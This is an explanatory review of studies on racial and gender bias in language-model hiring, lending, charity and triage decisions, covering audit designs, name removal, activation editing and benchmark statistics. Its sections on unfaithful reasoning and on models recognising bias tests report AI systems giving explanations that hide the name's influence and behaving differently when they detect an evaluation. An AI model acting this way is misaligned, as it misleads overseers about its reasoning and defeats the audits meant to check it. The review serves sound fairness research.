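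The researchers tested the effect of strictness directly by telling models that the job was highly competitive and that only the top 10% of candidates should pass. The models also wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. Without the 10% limit, this reasoning had brought Gemini's average race gap close to zero and reduced GPT-4o's to 3.8 points. With the limit, the gap rose to 4.6 points for GPT-4o and to between 7 and 8 points for Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in these tests because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

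When most applicants are rejected, a gap of a few percentage points can be a large relative difference. When instructed to check for hidden assumptions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of applications with Black-coded names and 6.3% of those with White-coded names. Applications with White-coded names were accepted at half the rate of the others, far below the four-fifths threshold.

Strictness cannot be the whole explanation, though, because most of Gao and colleagues' models had much smaller gaps at similar yes rates. This is consistent with other null results from 2026 under minimal prompts. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, in slightly different versions. Its race gap was −0.4 with Gao and colleagues' short prompt, which also named a real company, and −8.4 with the Meta prompt. A company's name alone therefore does not seem to produce a large gap. The culture text may produce one, but the studies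 also used different résumés and wording.

The Meta prompt was not fully realistic either, because it described the company's values at length but gave almost no job requirements. Karvonen accepted this criticism in replies to comments on his post about the study, *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*. He explained that the résumés covered such a wide range of skills and experience that most would not have suited any one job. Without requirements to check, a model has to rely more on its general impression of a candidate, where a name may have more influence. The experiment does not show whether a full job description would shrink the gaps.

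### The reasons the models gave

An employer might not catch bias by reading a model's explanations. In conditions where the decisions showed a clear gap, Karvonen and Marks found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. They examined more than 1,000 responses, according to the post, by searching the written reasoning for keywords and having GPT-4o review it.

The researchers looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In the condition they examined, it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name, and none of the model's explanations mentioned the name's effect.

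In one example, the model evaluated the same résumé under two names, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both times it noted about twenty years of experience, an engineering degree, a military background and poor presentation. It decided that Williams's skills would transfer to a technology company and that she deserved an interview despite the formatting. It rejected Baker because of the formatting, his government background and his lack of experience at modern technology companies. Either explanation would look reasonable to a reader who hadn't seen the other.

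Some of the 63 changes may be ordinary variation. The evidence of bias is the imbalance across all the pairs, which can't be seen in any single explanation. The post also points out that a model can decide on a résumé without writing out its reasoning, so the text may be a justification for a decision already made. Researchers have since looked for other biases that models act on but do not mention.

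Asking for reasons does not reliably reduce bias either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with and without a request for a short explanation before the decision. The average difference between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly when models had to explain themselves, although some models improved.

### What developers test before release

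Developers report their safety tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists three tests under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark tests whether the model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about short scenes involving people from different groups. Anthropic lists the same three tests in its card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

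The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* lists only one bias test, a "first-person fairness" evaluation that checks whether ChatGPT answers users differently depending on their names. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes a large study of this kind, covering 66 tasks and names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. These tests vary the name of the person asking for help, but in hiring the name belongs to the person the model is judging.

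None of these is like the test Tamkin and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2023, which compared decisions about matched applicants. Developers may run such tests without publishing them, but an employer cannot tell from these cards whether a model will treat applicants equally.

A good score on the question-answering benchmark is a weak substitute. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that accuracy on the benchmark's answerable questions fell from 88% to 81% to 72% across recent Claude versions, while Opus 4.8's bias scores stayed close to zero. When Opus 4.8 got such a question wrong, it almost always replied that the answer could not be determined, which a screening tool that has to answer yes or no cannot do.

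### Removing the name

If instructions are unreliable, an employer can delete the name before the model sees the application. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches as remedies for gender bias. The researchers converted 60 US résumés into the standard Japanese format, paired each with twelve men's and twelve women's first names, and had five models score the candidates from 1 to 10.

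Candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. An instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender reduced the advantage to 0.14, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction. Software that replaced the name with a neutral placeholder removed nearly all of the advantage.

The placeholder was bound to work because the two versions differed only in the name, so replacing it gave the model the same text twice. The test does show how noisy the scores were, since 17% of the identical pairs received different scores even with the temperature at zero. GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications with the placeholder, so the researchers had to leave that model out of this comparison.

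Real résumés contain other clues to a person's background, as Karvonen and Marks demonstrated with colleges. They removed the personal details and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two areas, Washington and Atlanta.

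With the Meta prompt, all four open-weight models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, by 2.3 to 7.6 points on average. For Gemma-3 12B, the college alone produced a gap about three quarters as large as the one names had produced. A college can also suggest prestige or a particular kind of education, so race may not explain all of the difference.

Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities suggested a candidate's ethnicity. They added these details to 100 nameless résumés written for real job advertisements in Singapore, making 4,000 versions. The models could identify the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. They generally preferred versions suggesting Chinese or White candidates to versions suggesting Malay or Indian ones. When a model compared each version with the original résumé,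 the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average.

An activity such as a robotics club might also signal a useful skill. But in a follow-up, the researchers changed only the stated language, which none of the jobs required. With all four models tested, the version associated with Chinese candidates won most often. The models in this study favoured Singapore's majority group, so the preference for minority candidates that Karvonen and Marks found with US prompts does not hold in every setting.

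Deleting the languages would not hide a candidate's background either. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave every résumé the same language and varied only the descriptions of community work, activities and interests. Nine open-weight models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They always identified it from explicit clues, but from faint ones their success rates ranged from 9% to 69%. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender also remained detectable in German résumés written by language models, even after the researchers anonymised the résumés and made the wording gender-neutral.

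A model that can infer someone's background does not necessarily act on it. Chen and Xiao also had the models score the résumés against Australian job descriptions, and any common effect of ethnic background was below 0.13 points out of 100. Their yes-or-no shortlisting test was less informative because most models accepted everyone.

They also showed that the question format can create a gap. When the models had to choose between two résumés, the selection rates suggested severe discrimination. But most models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when they were allowed to, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

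Tan and colleagues allowed ties in their comparisons, so this problem does not account for their result. In their other test, they counted which résumés received the highest score for each job. A résumé that scores one point below an otherwise identical one is left out of that group, so even tiny differences can affect the count. The same differences would barely change Chen and Xiao's average scores. Small differences matter more to an employer who interviews only the top few candidates than to one who accepts everyone above a modest score.

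### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks proposed a remedy that leaves the application alone and changes the model's processing of it. A model works through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. If names associated with different races shift these numbers in a consistent direction, software can cancel the shift while the model is running. This technique is known as affine concept editing. It has four steps at each layer:

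1. Average the activations for texts about each group. Call the averages *m₁* for White-coded and *m₂* for Black-coded people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies. Then rescale the list to length 1. The result, *u*, is the race direction.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along this direction, and find the midpoint: *b* = ½(*m₁*·*u* + *m₂*·*u*). The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.
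4. Move every new activation *v* to that midpoint: *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

The researchers did the same for gender, and applied both corrections at every layer and every position in the text.

In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, suppose the averages are *m₁* = (7, 6) and *m₂* = (1, 2). Their difference is (6, 4). If the first number normally varies by 2 and the second by 1, scaling gives (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 9.0 and 2.2 along this direction, and the midpoint is 5.6.

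Suppose the same résumé produces the activation (4, 7) under a White-coded name and (1, 3) under a Black-coded name. The first lies at 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.0, which is 2.4 too high, so the correction subtracts 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (2.56, 5.08). The second lies at 3.0, which is 2.6 too low, so the correction adds 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8). This also gives (2.56, 5.08), so the later stages of the model receive the same activation for both names.

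Anything at right angles to the race direction does not change, so a résumé with different qualifications would normally still end up at a different point. In a real model, the two versions may also differ in ways that one direction does not capture, so some of the gap can remain. Using the midpoint also helps keep the result within the usual range. A simpler method removes everything along the race direction, which in this example would turn (4, 7) into (−0.8, 0.6), far from that range. When the researchers tried the simpler method on the Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

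### How well the editing worked

Karvonen and Marks took the race and gender directions from Tamkin and colleagues' short invented cases and applied them to real résumés. The correction reduced the average gaps, typically to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also closed most of the gap between colleges, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction. They regard this as their best evidence that the models were treating the college as a sign of race.

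The low figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. After editing, Mistral's average race gap with the Meta prompt was +0.6, but the gaps for individual instructions ranged from −1.8 to +3.2. Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction.

An edit can also close the gap by changing how the model treats either group, or both. After editing, Mistral interviewed 33% of candidates with Black-coded names, down from 46%, while the rate for White-coded names stayed close to 33%. Gemma-3 12B had interviewed 48% of candidates with White-coded names and 59% of those with Black-coded names, and after editing it interviewed 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias. But removing bias would hardly raise both groups above the favoured group's original rate, so the edit must have changed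 something else in Gemma-3 12B as well.

General ability fell only slightly for most models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B and 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B, but by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

Karvonen confirmed in his replies that he had not tested whether further training would work as well. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt at their approach on two small models, which cut bias by about half but worked poorly when the prompt format changed. *Fairness Pruning* describes a related method for finding the individual neurons that respond to demographic details, so far tested on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

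### Who can apply each remedy

An employer or its software supplier can remove names from an application before sending it to a model. This removes the clearest signal of an applicant's demographic group, so the employer does not have to rely on the model to ignore it. They would also need to look for names in email addresses and references, and check that the model accepts the edited text. Colleges and activities can also signal this, but they are harder to delete because they can be relevant to the job.

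Anyone who writes the prompt can add an instruction with almost no effort, and researchers have tried the same remedy in lending. Its effect varies so much that an employer would have to test the instruction on matched pairs with the full prompt it plans to use, including the company profile. A test with a shortened prompt could miss disparate treatment entirely.

Internal editing requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set in training. An employer can edit an open-weight model that it runs itself, but not GPT, Claude or Gemini when it uses them through the developer's servers. Those developers could apply the method for their customers. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on open-weight models and only for two contrasts, Black against White and male against female, so a developer would have to find and test a new direction for each additional group it wanted to protect.

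## Rating one applicant or ranking several

Audits of the same language model have found bias in opposite directions, and differences in the type of decision may be one reason. In some audits, the model gives a single applicant a score, a salary or a yes or no, while in others it chooses among several applicants. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3-70B on both tasks, and the favoured groups differed between the tasks.

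In the hiring task, each model was given four first names, one each from lists of White-coded, Black-coded, Hispanic-coded and Asian-coded names, and picked the best candidate for a job. The prompt described the candidates only as having similar education and experience. When all four names were men's, GPT-3.5 chose the White-coded name most often in 30 of the 38 occupations where its choices clearly departed from an even split. With women's names, it did so in 35 of 40. It chose the Black-coded name most often in one occupation for each gender.

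In the salary task, the models read one short biography at a time and recommended a salary. GPT-3.5 offered Black men more than White men in 16 of 28 occupations and less in one. When the hiring list mixed men and women, GPT-3.5 chose White women most often in 28 of 40 occupations, but in the salary task it offered them less than White men in 19 of 28 occupations and more in none. Most of the salary advantages over White men were below 2%.

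Besides the number of candidates, the tasks differed in how much information they gave the model. The hiring prompt included almost nothing to judge except names. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the biographies from the salary task, both models made their best offers to White men in nearly every occupation where offers clearly differed. Missing information may therefore matter as much as comparison. Some other evidence suggests that comparison itself matters. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it judged people separately than when it compared them.

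### Choosing between two people

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the US think tank the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) tested 20 models on 24 kinds of choice between two people. Half were choices about who would receive a benefit, such as a promotion, mortgage or organ transplant, and half were about who would face a loss, such as a layoff, eviction or deportation.

A language model wrote a document for each person, such as a manager's evaluation. The two documents in a pair differed, so Rozado showed every pair twice and swapped the gender or ethnicity labels the second time. Any stronger document therefore benefited both groups equally.

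When the outcome was favourable, the models chose women 56.4% of the time. Removing each person's stated gender and leaving only the names reduced this to 54.1%. When the outcome was unfavourable, they chose men 51.3% of the time, a much smaller difference.

Ethnicity had less effect. When ethnicity was stated outright and the outcome was favourable, the models taken together chose White candidates slightly less often, but most individual models showed no significant difference. When only names signalled ethnicity, the models selected the groups at roughly equal rates. No model showed a significant ethnic difference when the outcome was unfavourable.

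The order of the candidates mattered more than either trait. In the favourable choices between a man and a woman, the models picked whoever came first 57.2% of the time.

Rozado asked only for choices between two people, so these results cannot show whether individual ratings would have differed. He cites an earlier study of résumés in which models chose women more often from pairs but favored them only slightly when assessing each résumé alone.

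### Dividing money among people who need help

A researcher can isolate the effect of the format only by asking the same models different questions about the same people. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) did this with 14 models and 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the requests by hand, using about 1.3 million real campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe as a guide to their length and content.

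Only the name in a request signalled race and gender. Lukk used 40 full names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. He chose names that people had rated as suggesting similar levels of competence and hard work, which reduces the risk that a difference in results between names reflects those impressions instead of race.

The models rated a single request from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, or divided $10,000 among them. For ranking and dividing, Lukk presented the requests in two ways. In a transparent audit, the requests in a prompt differ only in the name, so the purpose of the test is easy to see. In a disguised audit, the names come with different requests in a balanced design, so no single prompt looks like a test of bias. The table shows how this works for four stories, A to D.

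| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, A | Black, B | Hispanic, C | Asian, D |
| 2 | Black, C | White, D | Asian, A | Hispanic, B |
| 3 | Hispanic, D | Asian, C | White, B | Black, A |
| 4 | Asian, B | Hispanic, A | Black, D | White, C |

Each group appears once with every story and once in every position. Suppose a model ignores names and always gives $4,000 to story A and $2,000 to each of the others. Over the four prompts, every group then receives $4,000 once and $2,000 three times, an average of $2,500. A difference between the group averages would suggest that the names affected the amounts.

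When the models rated requests one at a time, they favoured minority claimants. Black-coded names scored 0.09 points higher than White-coded names, Hispanic-coded names 0.06 and Asian-coded names 0.05. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian-coded names placed an average of 0.067 positions behind White-coded names, or about one place lost in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic-coded names placed 0.044 positions behind, a difference that chance could explain, and Black-coded names showed no clear difference. Only Asian-coded names went from a clear advantage to a clear penalty, and both effects were tiny.

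The transparent and disguised audits differed more sharply when models divided money. In the transparent audits, where requests differed only in the name, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. The main exception was xAI's Grok 4.20, which did so in only about a third of the sets that varied race. In the disguised audits, the typical model split the money equally in 2% of sets that varied race and 28% of sets that varied gender. The average racial gap was $36 in transparent audits and $121 in disguised ones, or 1.4% and 4.8% of an equal share. The gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

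These dollar figures measure the size of each model's gap but not which group it favoured, so chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Chance can't create a gap when a model gives everyone $2,500, but it can when a model gives different amounts for different stories. Some of the rise from $36 to $121 may therefore be noise. This could be checked by dividing names from a single racial group into arbitrary sets and measuring the gap between them.

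The reason a person needed help had a much larger effect. In one set of rent requests, the claimant had lost the use of a car and with it most of their income. The cause was an accident in one version, engine trouble the claimant had put off checking in another, and a crash after drinking in a third. On average, models gave $469 more to people whose problem had an outside cause than to people who had caused it themselves. People who had caused their own problem received $691 more than people whose problem came from something heavily stigmatised, such as drinking.

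Claimants who had started to address a stigmatised problem received $795 more on average than those who had not. Grok 4.20 gave them $3,508 more, and the average without it is about $590. These amounts depend on the wording of the task. When Lukk told models to consider who was most deserving, the typical gap between claimants whose problems had outside causes and those who had caused their own more than doubled.

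Even so, the cause of need shifted several times as much money as race did, and in the same direction across nearly all models and tasks. A funder might reasonably consider a claimant's story but not their race, so this does not make the racial gaps acceptable. But because the story has such a large effect, two stories in a test must be very well balanced before anyone can attribute a $121 difference to the names.

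### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the change of direction also occurs when models assess job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. For each domain, the researchers took 12 profiles without names from AgentFairBench and added the 40 names Lukk had used. In all, they sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra.

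The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in sets of four. Vohra and Ravikiran, unlike Lukk, told the models that ties were allowed. Before collecting the data, they also fixed their main test, which was whether the difference between Black-coded and White-coded job applicants changed direction between rating and ranking. Fixing the test in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever comparison turns out best.

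They found no such change. They also planned 36 comparisons across three domains, three question formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian against White, and women against men). None was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Black-coded names may still have a small rating advantage. Job applicants with Black-coded names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White-coded names, about half the difference in Lukk's study, and borrowers with Black-coded names scored 0.045 points higher. Each result would have been significant if it had been the only test. In triage, the difference was close to zero. When the researchers let two of the models reason before rating job applicants, the advantage in those models' ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

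In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the rates for Black-coded and White-coded names differed by only 0.2 percentage points, again too little to distinguish from zero. This format can hide differences that a score would reveal. When Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A name that moved the score slightly would not have changed that decision either.

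Vohra and Ravikiran also describe a false alarm. Two rewordings of the rating instruction each seemed to produce a penalty of about 0.4 points for Black-coded names, but a mistake in distributing the names had put Black-coded names on weaker applications in that part of the experiment. When they distributed the names evenly, the penalty vanished.

### How much a null result can rule out

Vohra and Ravikiran's main test found "no significant difference", but it was too imprecise to be good evidence that no difference existed. Its margin of error was wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's.

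Vohra and Ravikiran tested the sensitivity of the triage ranking audit by planting disparities, or adding biases of known size to the data, and seeing whether the analysis found them. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations, a measure of how much the ranks normally vary, the analysis estimated 0.48. It estimated 0.19 for a planted disparity of 0.25 and 0.08 for one of 0.10, but they could not distinguish the 0.08 from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty is about 0.06 standard deviations on this scale, so the analysis would detect a large bias but not one of the size in dispute.

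An equivalence test addresses the problem more directly because it checks whether the data rule out any effect as large as a chosen margin, whereas an ordinary test checks only whether they rule out zero. Vohra and Ravikiran set the margins at the sizes Lukk had published, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings.

Their first sample of hiring rankings was too small to pass, so they collected 600 more sets of four applicants for the models to rank. With all the data combined, Black-coded names came 0.008 positions ahead of White-coded names, with a standard error of about 0.027. The test uses a 90% interval:

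0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 ≈ −0.036 to +0.052

The whole interval lies between −0.067 and +0.067, so the result rules out a hiring penalty of the published size for Black-coded names. The test is somewhat less convincing than one planned from the start because the researchers, as they disclose, decided to collect the extra data after seeing their first result.

This test also covers a different group from the finding that prompted it. Lukk found a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions for claimants with Asian-coded names and none for those with Black-coded names. The larger hiring sample rules out an effect of that size for Black applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran chose the figure because it was the largest ranking effect Lukk reported.

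The lending and triage rankings can't rule out a penalty of that size. The smallest differences they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending, about twice the published effect, and 0.232 in triage, about three and a half times. The ratings were more precise and ruled out an advantage for Black-coded names as large as Lukk's in all three domains, though only narrowly in hiring.

Tests of the same models can measure differences precisely for one outcome and imprecisely for another. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models descriptions of patients one at a time and signalled race and sex by name or by an explicit label. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was statistically significant after correction, and every difference in rated pain was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. But in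 a smaller study of four models, they could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models decided to give opioids.

### When a model recognises the test

Lukk suggests that models split money equally in transparent audits because they detect a bias test, or because the prompts resemble bias tests from their training. He also offers the simpler explanation that equal treatment is the right answer when requests differ only in a name. He notes that models rarely split the money equally when requests differed in the cause of need. But the cause of need is a reason to treat people differently, so this result does not show that equal splitting is specific to race and gender.

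A better comparison varies a detail that is irrelevant to the decision and unrelated to race or gender. Vohra and Ravikiran included sets of four profiles that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, with all the names from one group. To check for false alarms, they also included disguised sets with all the names from one group. In separate sessions, they showed the models the earlier prompts and asked what each was for, once with a list of possible answers and once as an open question.

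| Names | Applications | Sets with tied ranks | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each racial group | Identical | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| All from one group | Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| One from each racial group | Different | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| All from one group | Different | 0% | 74% | 5% |

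The models gave equal ranks whenever the applications differed only in race or only in a hobby, so the ties are not a special response to race. The models also described these prompts as fairness tests, but every set that was easy to recognise as a test also contained otherwise identical applications. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of the applications being otherwise identical.

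When a model ties all four applicants at rank 1, every group has an average rank of 1, so the difference between groups is zero. This result is the same whether the model has no racial preference or would favour one group whenever the applications differed. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore base all their ranking results on the disguised sets. The ties do show that a model can treat identical applicants equally when it sees them together. But employers seldom receive four identical applications, so the ties are weak evidence of how it would rank real ones.

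When asked the purpose of disguised sets, the models answered very differently depending on whether they were given a list of options. When the list included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", they chose it for 70% of the sets that varied race and 74% of those that did not, so the list evidently suggested the answer. When asked openly, they almost never mentioned fairness. Wording also mattered in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), where questions that worked well for detecting one model's awareness of a test did little better than chance with others.

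Recognising a test can change how models behave in other tasks. In a *Value Leakage* (2026) experiment on bias unrelated to names, telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias of almost every model shown. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six open-weight models used for a person with a given physical feature. Prompts that mentioned gender or looked like test questions made the models use "they" more and "he" less. Small changes to the prompts of earlier studies sometimes reversed the bias.

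This is a smaller worry for audits that show the model one application at a time, such as the one by Gao, Jiang and Yan, because the prompt doesn't reveal that a matching application exists. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models openly about single-profile prompts, the models never described them as fairness tests.

### Position in the list

The order in which applicants were listed affected their rankings. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets, being listed first moved an applicant up by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest racial or gender difference was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that list order matters more than names.

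Being first is an advantage in some experiments but not in others. Chen and Xiao found that models overwhelmingly picked the first of two résumés when they could not declare a tie. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, all four models did better at picking the stronger résumé when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that models tended to favour earlier options when all the options were good and later ones when they were poor, which is one possible reason for such differences.

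Models may use position to break ties. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presents evidence that models forced to choose between two options use position to express indifference. Averaging their answers over both orders gave better predictions of their other choices. But tie-breaking can't explain every case, because Roy and colleagues allowed ties and position still affected choices between résumés with different qualifications.

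Researchers can keep position from distorting their results by rotating the names, as Lukk did. But an employer who sends applicants to a model in a fixed order, such as alphabetically by surname, could help or hurt groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet, even if the names themselves don't affect the model's decisions. Rozado recommends running each comparison several times in random order and averaging the results.

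### Why the two studies may disagree

Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that the ranking penalty Lukk found may come partly from forcing models to rank equal requests. His instructions did not allow ties, but some models broke the required format to give them anyway, in 6.8% of the transparent sets that varied race. Adding these answers back barely changed the penalty for Asian-coded names.

The disguised sets also count against this explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated Lukk's penalty from his published data and found that it was larger in disguised sets (0.075 positions) than in transparent ones (0.050). If forced choices between identical requests had caused the penalty, it should have been larger in the transparent sets. Their own models, when allowed to give ties, tied none of the disguised sets.

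A more likely reason is how similar the candidates were in quality. Lukk wrote stories that were meant to be roughly interchangeable, so a slight preference for a name could change their order. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets mixed profiles from four levels of quality, so a slight preference would rarely lift a weak applicant above a strong one. If this is right, their result applies best to the early sorting of a varied pool and less to the choice between similar finalists. Neither study tested closely matched job applicants in disguised sets.

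The two studies had no models in common, so the choice of models could matter too. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran ran some of Lukk's original requests through their own five models. Asian-coded names again ranked lower, by 0.064 positions, and Black-coded names again received higher ratings, but chance could explain both results. They are slight evidence that the difference lies in the materials, but they don't show which aspect of the materials is responsible.

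Vohra and Ravikiran also used only 12 profiles per domain, while Lukk used 75 templates. Their results did not change much when they left out each profile in turn, so no single profile explains them. But this check can't show how models would treat kinds of applicants missing from all 12 profiles.

Both studies used short prompts that asked only for numbers, and both mostly turned off or limited the models' reasoning. Karvonen and Marks found their largest gaps only after adding details about a company, so finding no gap with a short prompt does not show that there would be none in a tool whose prompts include such details. Lukk's study is good evidence that transparent audits can miss differences, but the ranking penalty he found is small, clear for only one group and not yet confirmed outside charitable aid.

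## AgentFairBench: hiring, lending and triage decisions

The profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran reused come from AgentFairBench, a set of tests that Morla and colleagues first published in June 2026 and have since revised. In these tests, models make decisions about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose names suggest different groups. In four of the hiring tests, applicants with White men's names scored slightly lower than the others, but the researchers decline to generalize from this. They put more weight on correcting a common calculation that had made their own first results look like substantial bias.

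### Why test decisions instead of answers?

Benchmarks that ask questions about groups, like the one in Anthropic's system cards, can miss bias in decisions. A model can learn to answer "unknown" and still judge individuals differently when the name is one detail among many.

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, found a large gap of this kind in GPT-4o. They told the model what someone had done, such as evacuating before a flood, and asked which group the person most likely belonged to. They also had the model play people from each group and make the choice as that person. They found significant bias in 1 of 12 cases with the direct questions and in 11 of 12 with the role-play.

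This is weaker evidence about hiring than it may seem, because GPT-4o wrote a description of each character before the role-play, including how likely the character was to evacuate. When Li and colleagues left out the descriptions and gave only a name and a group label, the racial and gender differences in the flood scenario disappeared. Much of the gap may therefore come from GPT-4o writing stereotyped characters. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 506 everyday decisions in which the newer GPT-5.4 also chose differently depending on the character it played. The researchers searched for such cases deliberately, so the total does not show how common they are.

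In both studies the model plays a member of the group, whereas a hiring agent judges one. AgentFairBench tests the second situation.

### What the models see and decide

The benchmark has 48 profiles of invented people, 24 for hiring and 12 each for lending and triage. Each profile gives 40 to 75 words of relevant facts, such as work experience, credit history or vital signs, and leaves out age, pronouns and location. Morla and colleagues then add a full name from one of six groups: White, Black or Hispanic men or women. The names, five per group, include Greg Walsh, Lakisha Washington and Jose Rodriguez. The model sees one profile under one name at a time.

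Every request asks for a yes-or-no decision and a score:

| Domain | Decision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Advance the candidate to an interview? | 0 to 100 |
| Lending | Approve the loan? | Interest-rate tier, from 1 (best) to 5 |
| Triage | Escalate the patient for urgent evaluation? | Urgency level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 |

In the prompt the models received, 1 is the most urgent triage level, although the paper's description of the benchmark reverses the scale. Recording both outputs matters because a lender could approve everyone and still charge some groups more.

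Twenty of the 48 profiles are borderline, meaning either decision would be reasonable. One practitioner in each field reviewed the profiles and agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels. The triage reviewer objected that triage sets priorities and does not turn patients away, so a yes-or-no decision fits that domain poorly.

The prompt also contains one of five instructions, which the researchers call conditions:

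1. **Direct decision:** decide immediately.
2. **Step-by-step reasoning:** think through qualifications, risks and fit before deciding.
3. **Simulated panel:** imagine an advocate and a sceptical reviewer who debate the case and agree on a decision.
4. **Request for more information:** say whether one more item, such as a reference check, is needed, then give a provisional decision.
5. **Length-matched control:** use only the information in the profile and apply the criteria uniformly.

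The control is nearly the same length as the step-by-step instruction but does not ask for reasoning. If both change the decisions in the same way, the extra length could be the cause. The control is not perfectly neutral, though, because it tells the model to apply criteria uniformly, which resembles a mild instruction against bias.

### One model call and no tools

Each condition is a single model call. In the simulated panel, one model simulates both speakers. In the information condition, no tool runs, so the model decides without the information it requested. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues described the panel as two agents and the information condition as tool use, but they later corrected both descriptions.

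The required reply contains only the decision, the score and, in the information condition, whether the model requested more information. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model with no separate reasoning stage, therefore probably could not reason step by step even when prompted to.

The benchmark matches the simplest kind of screening tool, in which software sends a model an application and acts on the reply. A more capable agent might search the web for an applicant, write to a referee and update a file before deciding, and the name could affect every step. Searches for different names return different pages, so even a model that treats the names alike could end up with different evidence. An agent might also follow up on one applicant's missing document but not another's. AgentFairBench cannot measure whether small differences like these add up over many steps or cancel out.

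AgentFairBench is not a test of multi-step, tool-using agents, though its name suggests otherwise. A comparison table in *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of the same researchers, wrongly classes it as one.

### Why six groups look more biased than two

In their earlier draft, Morla and colleagues averaged the difference between the highest and lowest of the six scores each profile received. This average was about 2.4 times the noise floor, which was the average difference between two runs of the same application. They interpreted this as substantial disparity.

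The comparison was unfair because the highest and lowest of six numbers are usually further apart than two numbers chosen at random. For example, two fair dice differ by 1.94 on average, while the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by 4.12.

Suppose a model's scores for identical requests follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two scores will differ by 1.128σ on average, and the highest and lowest of six will differ by 2.534σ. With no bias at all, the six-group spread will therefore exceed the two-run difference by a factor of:

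2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25

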